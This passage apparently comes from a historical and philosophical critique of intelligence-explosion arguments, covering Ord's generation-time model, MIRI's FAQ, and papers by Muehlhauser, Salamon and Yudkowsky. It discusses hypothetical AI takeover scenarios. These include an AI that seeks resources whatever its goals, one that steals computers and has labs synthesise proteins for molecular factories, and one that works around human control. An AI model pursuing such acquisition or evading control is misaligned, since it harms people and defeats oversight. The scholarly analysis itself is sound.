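Thorstad then turns to Turing, whom Chalmers used as an example to argue that slightly better designers build much better things. Thorstad calls this the "observational argument" and objects that it samples a single moment, very early in the history of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also objects that it conflates intelligence with the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and it is far from obvious that Turing's computers could design anything. These objections are decisive against the example,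 though Chalmers could still require the thesis to hold for only a limited number of generations.

Thorstad sets a higher standard than Chalmers's conclusion requires. He defines the singularity hypothesis as a long period of accelerating growth, and he notes that growth of 2% a year would take almost 350 years to multiply intelligence by a thousand. But Chalmers suggested 100 times human intelligence as a measure of AI++, which the same growth would reach in about 233 years. That is too slow for Chalmers's amplification premise, which allows decades, but AI++ would still arrive within centuries. Thorstad's objections are stronger against a rapid explosion than against the bare conclusion that superintelligence will eventually arrive.

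Thorstad's own evidence on diminishing returns is compatible with an intelligence explosion. He reports that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts kept doubling about every two years, which amounts to an increase of about three million times. Better chips did not produce more human researchers, so companies had to hire many more of them. Artificial researchers running on the chips could have multiplied much more than eighteen-fold. Thorstad rightly replies to such arguments that ideas run out no matter who is looking for them, but the outcome depends on whether they run out faster than the researchers multiply.

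### Ord on returns and generation time

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works through this question mathematically. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, starts with a growth model by the economist Charles Jones. Let *A* be the level of technology and *L* the amount of research labor. Then, with a constant *k*,

rate of increase of *A* = *k* × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β, which is above 0, represents ideas getting harder to find. If the number of researchers stays fixed, *A* grows more slowly than an exponential. If AI does the research, *A* is its computational efficiency, and the stock of computers is fixed, then *L* is proportional to *A* and the total exponent on *A* becomes 1 + λ − β. Growth is then faster than exponential whenever λ is greater than β. With λ at 0.75, for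 example, an explosion follows if β is 0.5 but not if it is 1.

Thorstad's examples of drugs and chips are evidence that β is above zero, which this model already assumes, but they don't establish that it is above λ. But Ord points out that a model of this kind describes an explosion of labor, not of intelligence, because the number of researchers grows while each stays as clever as before. Hutter made the same distinction, and it means that defenders of Good's argument still have to show that the machines would become better at thinking.

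Ord also helps settle how much the choice of scale matters. Elo ratings, the usual measure of chess strength, are logarithms of a player's odds of winning. When Elo rises linearly, the odds therefore rise exponentially, so Thorstad's evidence from chess and Go could support either description. Thorstad's weather and oil reservoir cases do not have this particular problem.

Ord finds that if a quantity grows without limit in a finite time on one scale, it does so on many others. For example, if a measure goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. The result can differ only between a scale with a ceiling and one without, as in Hutter's chess example. Ord calls an infinity that appears on only one of those two scales a "coordinate singularity", after the infinities in physics that arise only from the way one measures. The proportionality thesis still depends on the scale, because it compares percentage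 gains.

His main result concerns generation time, the time it takes for one AI system to produce the next improvement. Growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the gains add up to infinity and the generation times add up to a finite total. Solomonoff's computers meet both conditions because each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before. If every generation takes at least a month, growth cannot become infinite by any given date, however large the gains are.

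The first condition also qualifies McDermott's objection that a series of shrinking gains reaches a limit. The objection holds if the gains shrink exponentially, as he supposed, but the sum of gains of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on grows without limit. That sum takes 12,367 generations to reach 10, so such gains would matter only if generations were extremely short.

Ord doubts that generation times can approach zero. Replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and improving a model's main training run takes months. Software wrapped around a model can change in seconds, but he thinks changing that software alone would soon stop yielding improvements. He therefore finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over the research, settle into a fast exponential when generations could get no shorter, and then level off.

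Chalmers's numbered argument still holds, because it does not require infinitely many generations. If the shortest possible generation were six months, 49 generations of 10% gains would take about 25 years, and he allows decades. His example of infinitely many generations in four years would fail, as would most hopes or fears of an explosion within days. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would replace one of the guesses with a measurement.

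## The Institute's question-and-answer pages, 2011 to 2013

While philosophers debated Chalmers's premises in a journal, the Singularity Institute explained the intelligence explosion to the public on its website. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run a popular atheism blog before joining the Institute, wrote the main explainers. He became its executive director in November 2011.

Good's passage had brought Muehlhauser to the Institute. He recalls in *My Own Story*, the preface to his online book, that he found it on the LessWrong site, he thinks in mid-2010. He writes that it "ran me over like a train" because it followed from things he already believed. He spent a week looking for counterarguments and then accepted that an intelligence explosion was likely, as long as science kept progressing. He read almost everything Yudkowsky had written, quit his job in Los Angeles and moved to Berkeley.

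He probably had the whole article when he wrote the explainers. The LessWrong wiki's *Intelligence explosion* page links to a copy on his blog, in a folder for February 2011.

### How the titles changed

The Institute's older explainer, a page called "What is the Singularity?", dates from 2002 according to the blog post *Singularity Institute* (2011). Another blogger copied its opening from the Institute's website in May 2011, under the same title, *What is the Singularity?* (2011). The page defined the Singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence", whether by AI, brain-computer interfaces or genetic engineering. By this definition, giving one person a good enough brain implant would count as a Singularity, and Good's argument would be about what happens afterward.

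In 2011 Muehlhauser announced on LessWrong, in *Singularity FAQ*, that he had written a new set of questions and answers for the Institute's website. In it he already used "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion, but not consistently. One reader pointed out that his answer to "When will the Singularity happen?" listed forecasts of different events. The event Kurzweil expected in 2045, for example, had little in common with the one Yudkowsky expected by 2060. Muehlhauser thanked the reader and said he had fixed the problem.

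He also posted *FAI FAQ draft*, an answer to "What is the Singularity?" for a planned set of questions about Friendly AI. The draft is probably from late 2011, because LessWrong numbers its posts in order and this one comes before his *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, posted on December 10, 2011. It explained the three senses of "singularity" in Yudkowsky's 2007 essay and credited Vinge with comparing the singularity to a black hole's event horizon. A reader objected that Vinge's 1993 article mentions neither black holes nor event horizons. The reader added that Wikipedia credited Vinge with a remark about black holes, but its source was the Institute's own "What is the Singularity?" page, which cited no source.

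Around the same time, Muehlhauser began *Facing the Singularity*, an online book for laymen. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012) lists six chapters he wrote that month, including "Plenty of Room Above Us" and "Don't Flinch Away". It also mentions updates to the website IntelligenceExplosion.com, so the Institute was using both "Singularity" and "intelligence explosion" at the time.

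The report also shows that these texts can't be reliably dated by their present wording. The page is from January 2012 but uses the name the organization took in 2013, followed by the old initials "SI", so somebody must have changed the name afterwards.

The new term appeared in the titles of the Institute's academic papers before it appeared in those of its public pages. Salamon and Bostrom (2011) already credited the phrase to Good in their January abstract, *The Intelligence Explosion*. Muehlhauser's draft lists a forthcoming chapter called "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", which became *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012). The Computer History Museum's *Luke Muehlhauser*, a biography from his time as director, still lists "a Singularity FAQ and Facing The Singularity".

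The book became *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser 2013). In the preface on its website, Muehlhauser still writes that machines will surpass human intelligence this century and that "this event — the 'Singularity'" will be the most important in history. The same sentence appears on MIRI's page for the book, with "the 'intelligence explosion'" in place of "the 'Singularity'".

The questions and answers became MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*. According to a note at the end, the page is up to date as of 2013 and was last modified in November 2015, so the new title probably dates from 2013 or a little earlier. The text is clearly a revision of the 2011 FAQ, because it contains changes that Muehlhauser made for LessWrong readers. One of them wanted him to explain why a simulated brain could run faster than a real one, so he added that "computer circuits communicate much faster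 than neurons do".

He gives no reason in the FAQ for the new title, but the Institute did explain why it was changing its own name. In December 2012, according to its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), it sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University and agreed to a new name "to reduce brand confusion". That might explain why the public pages were retitled, but not the title of the 2012 chapter, unless the Institute was already planning the sale.

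Dannil, a LessWrong reader, thought the Institute had retitled the book as a "political" move to distance itself from singularity hype. Dannil considered this a mistake because novelists, Kurzweil and the Institute itself had spent years making "singularity" exciting, whereas "intelligence explosion" had no emotional appeal. "'Facing The Singularity' would sell more copies," Dannil wrote. Dannil was guessing at the motive, but the guess fits the preface, where Muehlhauser says that his warning does not depend on Kurzweil's vision of accelerating change.

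The change also made the pages more accurate, since Muehlhauser had meant an intelligence explosion all along. Readers no longer had to learn which of several singularities he was discussing, and the title now used Good's own phrase.

### "The argument is this"

The first question in MIRI's FAQ is "What is the intelligence explosion?" Muehlhauser answers that Good expressed the idea in 1965, and quotes steps 1 to 6 of the passage without the control condition. He also omits Good's bracketed references to his own earlier texts, including the 1962 essay in which Good discussed a possible ceiling on machine intelligence. He marks this omission with an ellipsis in the preface to the book, but not in the FAQ.

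After the quotation Muehlhauser writes, "The argument is this", and gives a different argument:

1. Every year, computers surpass people at something new. In 1956 a program proved mathematical theorems, one of them more elegantly than Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and its Watson beat the best human players of the quiz game *Jeopardy!* in 2011. A robot called Adam formed its own hypotheses about yeast and tested them.
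2. Computers are still far less intelligent than people, but hardware, data, neuroscience and AI theory are all improving.
3. So we may one day design a machine that is better than people at designing AI.
4. That machine could improve its own intelligence, which would make it better at improving its intelligence, and so on.
5. It could quickly become vastly more intelligent than the smartest person.

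Muehlhauser's first two steps are reasons to expect a machine that could set off an explosion. Good's passage gives no such reasons, so only the last three steps correspond to it:

| Good's passage | Muehlhauser's explanation |
|---|---|
| The machine far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity. | The machine surpasses human skill at designing AI. |
| Designing machines is an intellectual activity. | He doesn't need this step, since he starts with skill at design. |
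| The machine could design even better machines. | The machine could improve itself "faster and better than humans can". |
| An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. | The improvement "could continue in a positive feedback loop". |
| Human intelligence would be left far behind. | The machine "quickly becomes vastly more intelligent" than anyone. |
| It is the last invention people need make. | He leaves this out. |
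| This holds only if the machine is docile enough to tell us how to control it. | He leaves this out here and discusses control in later answers. |

The change in the first row makes the argument easier to start, because a machine that beats us at a single task is more familiar and easier to imagine than one that beats everyone at everything. Muehlhauser has just listed several such tasks, and designing AI looks like one more. But Deep Blue's skill at chess was no use for anything else, so the list is evidence that machines can excel at one task without being good at others.

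Muehlhauser therefore has to assume, as Good did not have to, that a machine with one skill will acquire the others by improving itself. If it only got better at designing programs, it would run into what Chalmers called a correlation obstacle. Plausibly, nobody could be really good at designing a general intelligence without understanding a great deal else. In that case, the machine that starts the loop would have to be much closer to Good's than to Deep Blue, and the list of past successes gives less reason to expect it soon.

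In the third row, self-improvement replaces the design of successors, as it already had in Yudkowsky's writing. Muehlhauser put this idea directly below Good's words, as an explanation of them. Good never mentions a machine improving itself in the quoted passage, but a reader would have to compare the two paragraphs closely to notice.

Muehlhauser's explanation makes sense without the quotation. It appears in almost the same words in his draft about the three senses of "singularity", which cites Good at the end but doesn't quote him.

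In a later answer, Muehlhauser gives an example of a self-improving program, Eurisko, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat described in 1983. Eurisko could improve itself in a limited domain, but Muehlhauser says it could not reach human-level general intelligence. It shows that a program can improve itself without setting off an explosion, and he doesn't explain what a future machine would need that Eurisko lacked.

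Readers of the draft found other problems. One noticed that "faster and better than humans can" is ambiguous because Muehlhauser doesn't say what the humans are improving. If they are improving their own intelligence, the machine can easily outpace them, since human brains hardly change from one century to the next. If they are improving the machine, it has to outdo its own engineers. Only the second reading supports a sudden acceleration, but the wording is unchanged in the FAQ.

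Another reader objected to comparing machines with unaided people at all. People have not designed computers on their own for decades, and machines do a growing share of the work. On this view, machines would take over AI design gradually, and there might be no moment when they pass human skill and the loop begins. This objection is stronger against Muehlhauser's version than Good's, because Muehlhauser starts the explosion when one skill passes the human level. He could answer that a loop that starts gradually may still become very fast, but the FAQ does not cover this.

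### What the FAQ takes from Chalmers

Muehlhauser recommends Chalmers's 2010 paper as further reading and cites it in two answers. He also names Chalmers among the few researchers working on Friendly AI.

In one of the two answers, on whether an intelligence explosion might never happen, he repeats Chalmers's replies to Dreyfus, Penrose, Searle and Block. He adds the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that asking whether machines can think is like asking whether submarines can swim.

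Chalmers uses these replies to defend the equivalence premise, that there will be human-level AI. They do not address whether a more intelligent machine could keep creating better ones. Muehlhauser writes that other people who doubt that an explosion will come within a few centuries "don't have a specific objection" but expect hidden obstacles. Chalmers had described a specific objection in the paper Muehlhauser cites, that the gains might diminish with each generation. A reader of the draft had also asked how we know that increasing intelligence does not get exponentially harder. The reader thought the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate had mostly answered this and advised Muehlhauser to address it anyway, but the FAQ has no answer.

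Muehlhauser includes some of what Chalmers called defeaters, though he doesn't use the term. He says that a nuclear war, an asteroid or a lasting totalitarian government could prevent an explosion. Chalmers counted the machine's own reluctance among the most likely obstacles, but Muehlhauser says that an AI will "want" to improve itself whatever its goals are, much as Salamon had argued in 2009.

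Muehlhauser also separates speed from intelligence, as Chalmers does. A simulated human brain running a million times as fast as a real one would be no smarter. He says it could do more thinking in one second than a person does in 31 years, but this is wrong, because a million seconds is less than 12 days. He may have been thinking of the time such a brain would need for a year's thought, which is about 31 seconds.

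The other answer that cites Chalmers is the list of forecasts, now under the question "When will an intelligence explosion happen?" Muehlhauser writes that Chalmers "has over 1/2 credence in the intelligence explosion occurring by 2100", meaning that he thinks it more likely than not. But in the 2010 paper, Chalmers gave those odds to human-level AI and allowed decades more for each of the two later steps. If human-level AI arrived in 2090, his forecast would be right, but the explosion could easily come after 2100.

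The difference could be large. Suppose Chalmers gave human-level AI a 55% chance of arriving before 2100, and the steps to AI+ and AI++ then each had a 70% chance of being finished in time. The chance of AI++ by 2100 would be 0.55 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 27%. These numbers are only an illustration, but any real doubt about the later steps lowers that chance.

Other entries in the list are also about human-level AI, though Muehlhauser describes those correctly. He reports a 2005 survey with a median forecast of 2085, and a 2011 survey at an Oxford conference in which the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2050. At a 2006 conference, 41% of participants said machines would never reach human level. Only four of the eleven entries are explicitly about an intelligence explosion, and one of those is Chalmers's.

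## The Institute's academic papers, 2012 and 2013

While Muehlhauser was writing the FAQ, he was also writing for academics. In the post *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, ‘The Singularity and Machine Ethics’*, he asked LessWrong readers to comment on a chapter and thanked someone named Kevin for suggesting in February, presumably 2011, that he submit an abstract to the editors of a planned book. The editors posted the abstract, Muehlhauser and Helm (2011), *The Singularity and Machine Ethics*, on their blog that November.

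Eden, Moor and colleagues collected 20 chapters in *Singularity Hypotheses* and printed a short response by another author after most of them. The book's copyright date is 2012, but according to Springer's page, the e-book and hardcover came out in April 2013. The Institute was changing its name at about that time, so one of its chapters uses the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute, while the editors' introduction still uses Singularity Institute.

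### What the volume gave the Institute

The editors had sent their authors 15 questions, including whether and how anyone could refute the singularity hypothesis, and what the necessary and sufficient conditions for an intelligence explosion are. They hoped to move the subject beyond "the sometimes wild speculations of the blogosphere". The Institute's own writers had contributed a good deal of that speculation, and its staff wrote three of the chapters. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote about whether an intelligence explosion is likely, Muehlhauser and his colleague Louie Helm about its ethics, and Yudkowsky about Friendly AI.

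The volume gave the Institute a fixed text that scholars could cite, whereas the wording of its web pages had changed after publication. Muehlhauser and Salamon thank anonymous reviewers for their comments. The contents, which Steinhart, one of the editors, put online as *The Singularity Hypothesis*, list a printed response to each of the three chapters by someone outside the Institute: Robin Hanson, Jordi Vallverdú and Colin Allen. Earlier critics of the FAQ had left their comments on a blog.

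*Singularity Hypotheses* also drew some academic attention. Nazaretyan (2014) reviewed it in *Minds & Machines*, and the Stanford computer scientist Terry Winograd recommended it on the editors' blog. Marcus Hutter wrote on the publisher's page that the singularity had finally become a "scientifically acceptable topic". Endorsements are advertising, though, and Hutter was not a detached judge, since Muehlhauser and Salamon quote him at length and thank him for his comments.

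In their introduction, Eden and colleagues cite Good's 1965 article for an intelligence explosion, which they describe as a "runaway reaction" of "self-improvement cycles" in which each generation of machines appears faster than the last. So by 2012, academics outside the Institute were also crediting Good with the later version of his argument.

### Muehlhauser and Salamon's three claims

Muehlhauser and Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) opens with Vernor Vinge's joke that the best answer to whether computers will ever be as smart as humans is probably "Yes, but only briefly". It never quotes Good's passage, but it lists him, with works from 1959, 1965, 1970 and 1982, among people who had already discussed the question, including Turing, von Neumann, Solomonoff and Chalmers. A footnote adds that in 1970 he tried to forecast AI by counting past conceptual breakthroughs.

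Muehlhauser had put the passage at the top of the FAQ, so he probably didn't think it unimportant. But the chapter is a survey for specialists, who would want premises and evidence, and for a fuller treatment of the arguments he and Salamon refer readers to Chalmers and to a forthcoming book by Nick Bostrom. They defend three claims:

1. There is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100.
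2. If they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion.
3. An uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything we value, and a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

They first drop several assumptions that critics usually attack, such as that Moore's law will continue or that AI progress will speed up, and they point to chapters in the same volume by writers who expect a slowdown. They treat an intelligence explosion as an outcome that many paths could lead to, just as evolution has reached the eye by several routes. This is a sensible way to avoid relying on one detailed story, but it assumes that an intelligence explosion is possible, and unlike working eyes, one has never been observed.

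They are also more careful with their terms than Muehlhauser had been in the FAQ. They define human-level AI as AI that matches or exceeds people in "virtually all domains of interest", so it is general from the start. This removes a weakness of the FAQ, where the explosion begins with a machine that is better than people at the single task of designing AI.

The definition at the upper end of the scale changes too. Good and Chalmers compared their machines with any one person, while Muehlhauser and Salamon expect systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole". This much higher standard takes account of Hanson's point that a community can be a better designer than any of its members.

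For the first claim, they admit that nobody has a reliable way to forecast technology decades ahead. One of their methods is to imagine tossing a coin once a year after the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research got its name, with AI arriving the first time the coin comes up heads. If the chance of heads were 10% a year, the chance of 56 years without AI would be 0.9⁵⁶, or about 0.3%. If it were 1% a year, the chance would be about 57%. The 56 years without AI are therefore good evidence against AI next year, but very weak evidence about whether it will take one century or several.

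They then list things that might slow progress, including the end of Moore's law and a decision not to build AI, and things that might speed it up, including better algorithms. For example, Deep Blue used about 1.5 trillion instructions per second to play chess at world-champion level in 1997, and Deep Junior did the same in 2003 with a hundredth of that.

They also give weight to two theoretical results, Hutter's AIXI and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. Schmidhuber had cited the Gödel machine against Chalmers's view that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms for AI. But a machine that is optimal in theory may be hopeless in practice, and the working approximation of AIXI that they describe had learned noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and Pacman.

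Muehlhauser and Salamon conclude that it would be a mistake to be 90% confident either that AI will arrive this century or that it won't. They call this conclusion reasonable but not scientific.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

The argument for the second claim corresponds to Good's steps 3 to 5. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People are unlikely to be near the ceiling of possible intelligence, since we are merely the first animals to become this intelligent.
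2. AI has advantages that brains lack, so it could far surpass humanity.
3. Whatever its goals, an AI will want to become more intelligent, because that will help it achieve them.
4. Once people build an AI that is better than they are at designing AI, it may therefore start improving itself. Each improvement also improves "the intelligence that does the improving".
5. A large population of such AIs could then go through a rapid series of improvements and become superintelligent.

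The second step has the most detail. A skull limits a brain to 85–100 billion neurons, while an AI could fill a warehouse. Signals travel along nerve fibres at no more than 75 metres per second. Neurons also fire so slowly that the brain can't quickly do anything that takes more than about a hundred sequential steps. Engineers can edit an AI directly and copy it with its skills intact. If one AI became 10% better than the others at earning money per dollar of rented hardware, its copies could replace the others on every machine. Copies with the same goals would also avoid many of the conflicts that make human organizations inefficient.

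Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition of intelligence fits awkwardly with this list. They define it as an agent's power to achieve its goals across many domains, divided by the resources it uses. As they say in a footnote, this means extra computing power makes a machine more powerful but not more intelligent. An AI that grew by adding computers might take over the world without an intelligence explosion in their sense. That hardly matters for the danger, but it matters for Good's claim, which was about machines that design better machines, not just bigger ones.

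In step 4 they combine two ideas that earlier writers at the Institute had not clearly distinguished. They call the "self" in "self-improvement" a "misnomer", because an AI might edit its own code, create separate successors, or join other AIs in designing the next generation. This covers Good's original version, in which one machine designs another.

They also draw on Hanson for a point about timing. Suppose that AI does its share of AI design instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. Raising AI's share from 50% to 51% barely helps, because the work goes from 2 times to 2.04 times as fast as people could do it alone. Raising it from 98% to 99% doubles the speed, from 50 times to 100 times. At 100%, people no longer slow the work at all. This partly answers the LessWrong reader who thought that machines would take over AI design too gradually for an explosion to begin. A gradual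 takeover could end in a sudden acceleration, although the last few tasks may be the hardest to automate, and experiments and chip factories would still take time.

None of this shows that the improvements would keep coming. Muehlhauser and Salamon list the depletion of "low-hanging fruit", the easy discoveries that researchers make first, among the things that might delay human-level AI. They don't apply the same worry to an AI that is trying to improve itself, though it might run out of easy improvements too. They say that Chalmers discusses the process "in some detail" and add only a few points, including a footnote answering McDermott's claim about extendible methods. They leave aside how fast the takeoff would be. They therefore give less space to this step, the weakest in Good's passage, than to the advantages of computer hardware.

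The third claim rests mostly on step 3. An AI with no malice toward people might still use up what they need as it gathers resources for its own goals, and a more intelligent AI would be better at gathering them. Muehlhauser and Salamon therefore want AI safety research to move faster than research on making AI more capable.

### The criticism that Springer printed

Hanson's response follows their chapter, and a later LessWrong post, *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import”*, copies the response in full. He thinks the intelligence explosion is mostly irrelevant, though he doesn't dispute it.

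Hanson argues that human capacities have long grown at an increasing rate, and that values change faster when capacities do. Older people therefore spend more of their lives alongside younger, more powerful people whose values they dislike. He quotes Muehlhauser and Salamon's warning about AI, replacing "machines" and "AI" with "descendants". The warning still makes sense, so he concludes that their worry has little to do with whether our successors are artificial or how intelligent they are.

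He then attacks their remedy of holding back more capable AI until someone can give it stable and desirable goals. He compares this with political totalitarianism and calls people who want it "value totalitarians", because they would sacrifice growth to control everything that affects values. He also doubts that it could work, because either every team building AI would have to agree on good values or the first team to succeed would have to stop all the others.

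Muehlhauser and Salamon had already answered part of this in a footnote to their chapter, because Hanson had made a similar argument in his commentary on Chalmers. They wrote that earlier conflicts between generations destroyed particular peoples, but this one might end the human species. That is a good reply to the claim that nothing is new here, though it doesn't answer Hanson's objection about the concentration of power. The person who posted Hanson's comment on LessWrong added an informal reply on behalf of Muehlhauser and Salamon, arguing that calling a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our "child" would be no reason to treat it like one. On this view, Hanson still had to show that AI would resemble descendants in the ways that matter.

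Hanson's comment does not address the second claim, and neither do most of the skeptical chapters that the editors summarize. Theodore Modis argues that technologies follow S-shaped curves and level off. Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti argue that the pace of change is already slowing, and Yudkowsky wrote the response to their chapter. These are objections to accelerating change, which Yudkowsky had distinguished from Good's idea in 2007 and which Muehlhauser and Salamon had declined to rely on.

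Two other chapters come closer. A panel of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence was, in the editors' words, "highly skeptical" about grand predictions of an intelligence explosion. Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors compared belief in the singularity with fideism, the view that faith needs no support from evidence or reason. Michael Anissimov, who also worked for the Institute, wrote one of the responses to Bringsjord's chapter. Bringsjord had already attacked Chalmers's premises in the journal symposium, so the volume continued part of that debate.

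### Muehlhauser and Helm's machine with a lower bar

Muehlhauser and Helm begin by citing works by Good from 1959, 1965 and 1970 for the idea that, through an "intelligence explosion", a "self-improving" AI could become too powerful for people to stop. They too therefore credit him with the later version of his argument. They also write that Good "first articulated the idea", although Chalmers had pointed to an earlier science-fiction story.

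Their paraphrase of Good's definition is further from the text. They say that Good called any machine more intelligent than the smartest human "ultraintelligent", and that the more common term today is "superintelligence", for a machine much smarter than the smartest human. But Good's machine has to "far surpass" everyone, so it matches their definition of superintelligence. The definition they attribute to him is that of Chalmers's AI+, and a reader who relied on it would think Good expected the explosion to start at a lower level of intelligence than his passage says.

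Muehlhauser and Helm mostly use Good to introduce their own question of what goals to give such a machine. They ask readers to imagine an all-powerful "Golem Genie" that will return in fifty years and enforce whatever moral principles readers give it, exactly as worded, across the universe. If told to maximize pleasure, it may fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat one pleasant experience forever. If told to minimize suffering, it may painlessly kill everyone. If told to satisfy human desires, it may find it easiest to rewire people to want only to lie on the ground.

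Moral philosophers have found counterexamples to every simple theory, so Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that human values are too complicated to be written down as one. They suggest working from the preferences people would have under ideal conditions.

They compare the genie with "the intelligence explosion scenario predicted by Good and others". The comparison holds for the machine's power, but they added the literal-mindedness. Good expected the machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity, which would presumably include understanding what someone means. They could answer that a machine may understand what we meant and still pursue the goal we gave it.

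Springer's printed chapter kept the title of the 2011 abstract. Only the Institute's own reprint, which carries the name MIRI, has "Intelligence Explosion" in its title. The new title therefore probably dates from after the sale of the Singularity Summit, and a wish to avoid brand confusion may explain the Institute's change of vocabulary after all.

### Yudkowsky turns "unquestionably" into a number

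In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky returns Good's passage to the first page. He ends the quotation at the same word as Chalmers, then writes, "Many have since gone on to question Good's unquestionable". MIRI published the paper itself as a technical report, so it had no academic publisher and no printed response.

A footnote introduces Good by his academic standing, much as Chalmers had done. For an overview of the debate, Yudkowsky recommends Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter, Chalmers's paper, the commentaries on it and Chalmers's reply.

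These works often cite one another. Muehlhauser and Salamon cite Muehlhauser and Helm on why human values are hard to specify, and Muehlhauser and Helm cite them on the danger of AI. Both pairs cite Chalmers, whom Muehlhauser and Salamon also thank for comments. This is not improper, but the number of references can make the case look better supported than it is. A reader who wants to know why one improvement should lead to another can follow the citations from Yudkowsky to Muehlhauser and Salamon and then to Chalmers, whose answer depends on the proportionality thesis.

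Yudkowsky quotes the thesis and treats it as an open question. He leaves it to Chalmers and to Muehlhauser and Salamon to answer people who think an intelligence explosion is impossible in principle. He asks instead about what he calls the returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI can use its intellectual work to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which let it do more intellectual work, which it can use in the same way. Yudkowsky wants to know how much more work each round makes possible. Good's "unquestionably" amounts to a claim that the gains are large enough for the process to keep going and for the AI to leave people far behind.

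In his abstract, Yudkowsky describes Good's thesis as the idea that a machine "could build a smarter version of itself", which could build a smarter one still. This description falls between Good's machines, which design separate successors, and the Institute's machine, which rewrites its own code. Yudkowsky also insists that the thesis is different from a general speedup of the economy, which he says people now often call a "Singularity". Three years earlier, Chalmers had tried to reserve that word for Good's kind of explosion.

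### Fermi's pile and its slow neutrons

Yudkowsky illustrates the question with Fermi's reactor, as he had in 2008, but adds a detail that changes what the example shows. With the neutron multiplier *k* at 1.0006, the neutron level doubled every two minutes until Fermi's team shut the reaction down after 28 minutes.

It rose that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons from a splitting uranium atom are "delayed", which means that they come from the later breakdown of its fragments. For the "prompt" neutrons alone, which come out at once, *k* was 0.9946. That was too low to keep the reaction going, so it had to wait for the delayed neutrons. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

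When *k* is 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,155 rounds whichever neutrons are involved. The average round must therefore have lasted about a tenth of a second in Fermi's pile, and would have lasted about a ten-thousandth of a second with prompt neutrons alone, so the same *k* can give very different speeds. In 2008 Yudkowsky had stressed the size of *k*. Here he also considers the length of a round, which Toby Ord later examined as generation time.

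For AI, the equivalent of a prompt neutron is an improvement the system can make quickly, such as rewriting its software or renting more computers. The equivalent of a delayed neutron is an improvement that has to wait for something like a new chip factory. An AI that could keep improving only through new factories would leave people some time to intervene, as Fermi's pile left time to put the rods back in.

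Yudkowsky says he doesn't intend an argument by analogy, and he points out two differences between the pile and an AI. Fermi understood uranium well enough to predict when the pile would go critical, but nobody knows how hard it is to improve a thinking machine. An AI might also look for ways around obstacles to its goals, whereas uranium bricks don't try to push the control rod back out.

### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

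Yudkowsky then describes what people might expect if the metaphorical *k* were below 1, slightly above it or far above it.

- **The intelligence fizzle (*k* below 1).** Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each further step in performance. If an AI puts in an amount of work *w*, it gets back only about log(*w*). Suppose *w* is a million and the logarithm is to base 2. The AI gains about 20 units, and after adding them to its million it gains only about 0.00003 more. In this scenario engineers might build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but it would achieve less than he did because the easy discoveries are gone, and people would often be cheaper to employ.
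- **The intelligence combustion (*k* slightly above 1).** The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for many decades, although it is full of clever people who reinvest what they discover. Replacing brains with silicon gives no reason to expect anything different, and one AI would count for little beside more than seven billion people. Growth would speed up gradually, perhaps until the economy doubled every month to every year. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson but says that Hanson hasn't confirmed it.
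- **The intelligence explosion (prompt *k* far above 1).** People have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve the way those neurons work. An AI could do all three, so its growth should be much steeper than ours. Yudkowsky imagines one that rewrites itself, buys or steals computers, and then works out how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories, which make proteins that it uses to build molecular factories.

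The fizzle case rests on a real pattern, but the pattern comes from particular kinds of problem, and nobody has shown that designing minds is one of them. The combustion case uses the best data of the three, because economists have long measured growth. But all that growth came from brains that stayed the same, so we can learn little from it about minds that can improve themselves, and the explosion case relies on this weakness.

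Yudkowsky's positive evidence for an explosion comes from human evolution. He says it didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each gain in intelligence had been much harder than the one before, the later step should have taken far longer. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It counts against steeply diminishing returns up to the human level, but natural selection works very differently from design, and returns could still fall off above our level. The last part of his scenario has dated as well. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialized program with no general intelligence, made a breakthrough in predicting how proteins fold.

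Machines could become superintelligent by Chalmers's measure even if *k* were slightly below 1. His proportionality thesis amounts to a *k* of exactly 1. If gains shrink by 2% a generation, *k* is 0.98, at which the reaction in a reactor dies out. But machines that start with a 10% gain would still become superintelligent before they leveled off. How far the process goes therefore depends on the size of the first gain as well as on *k*.

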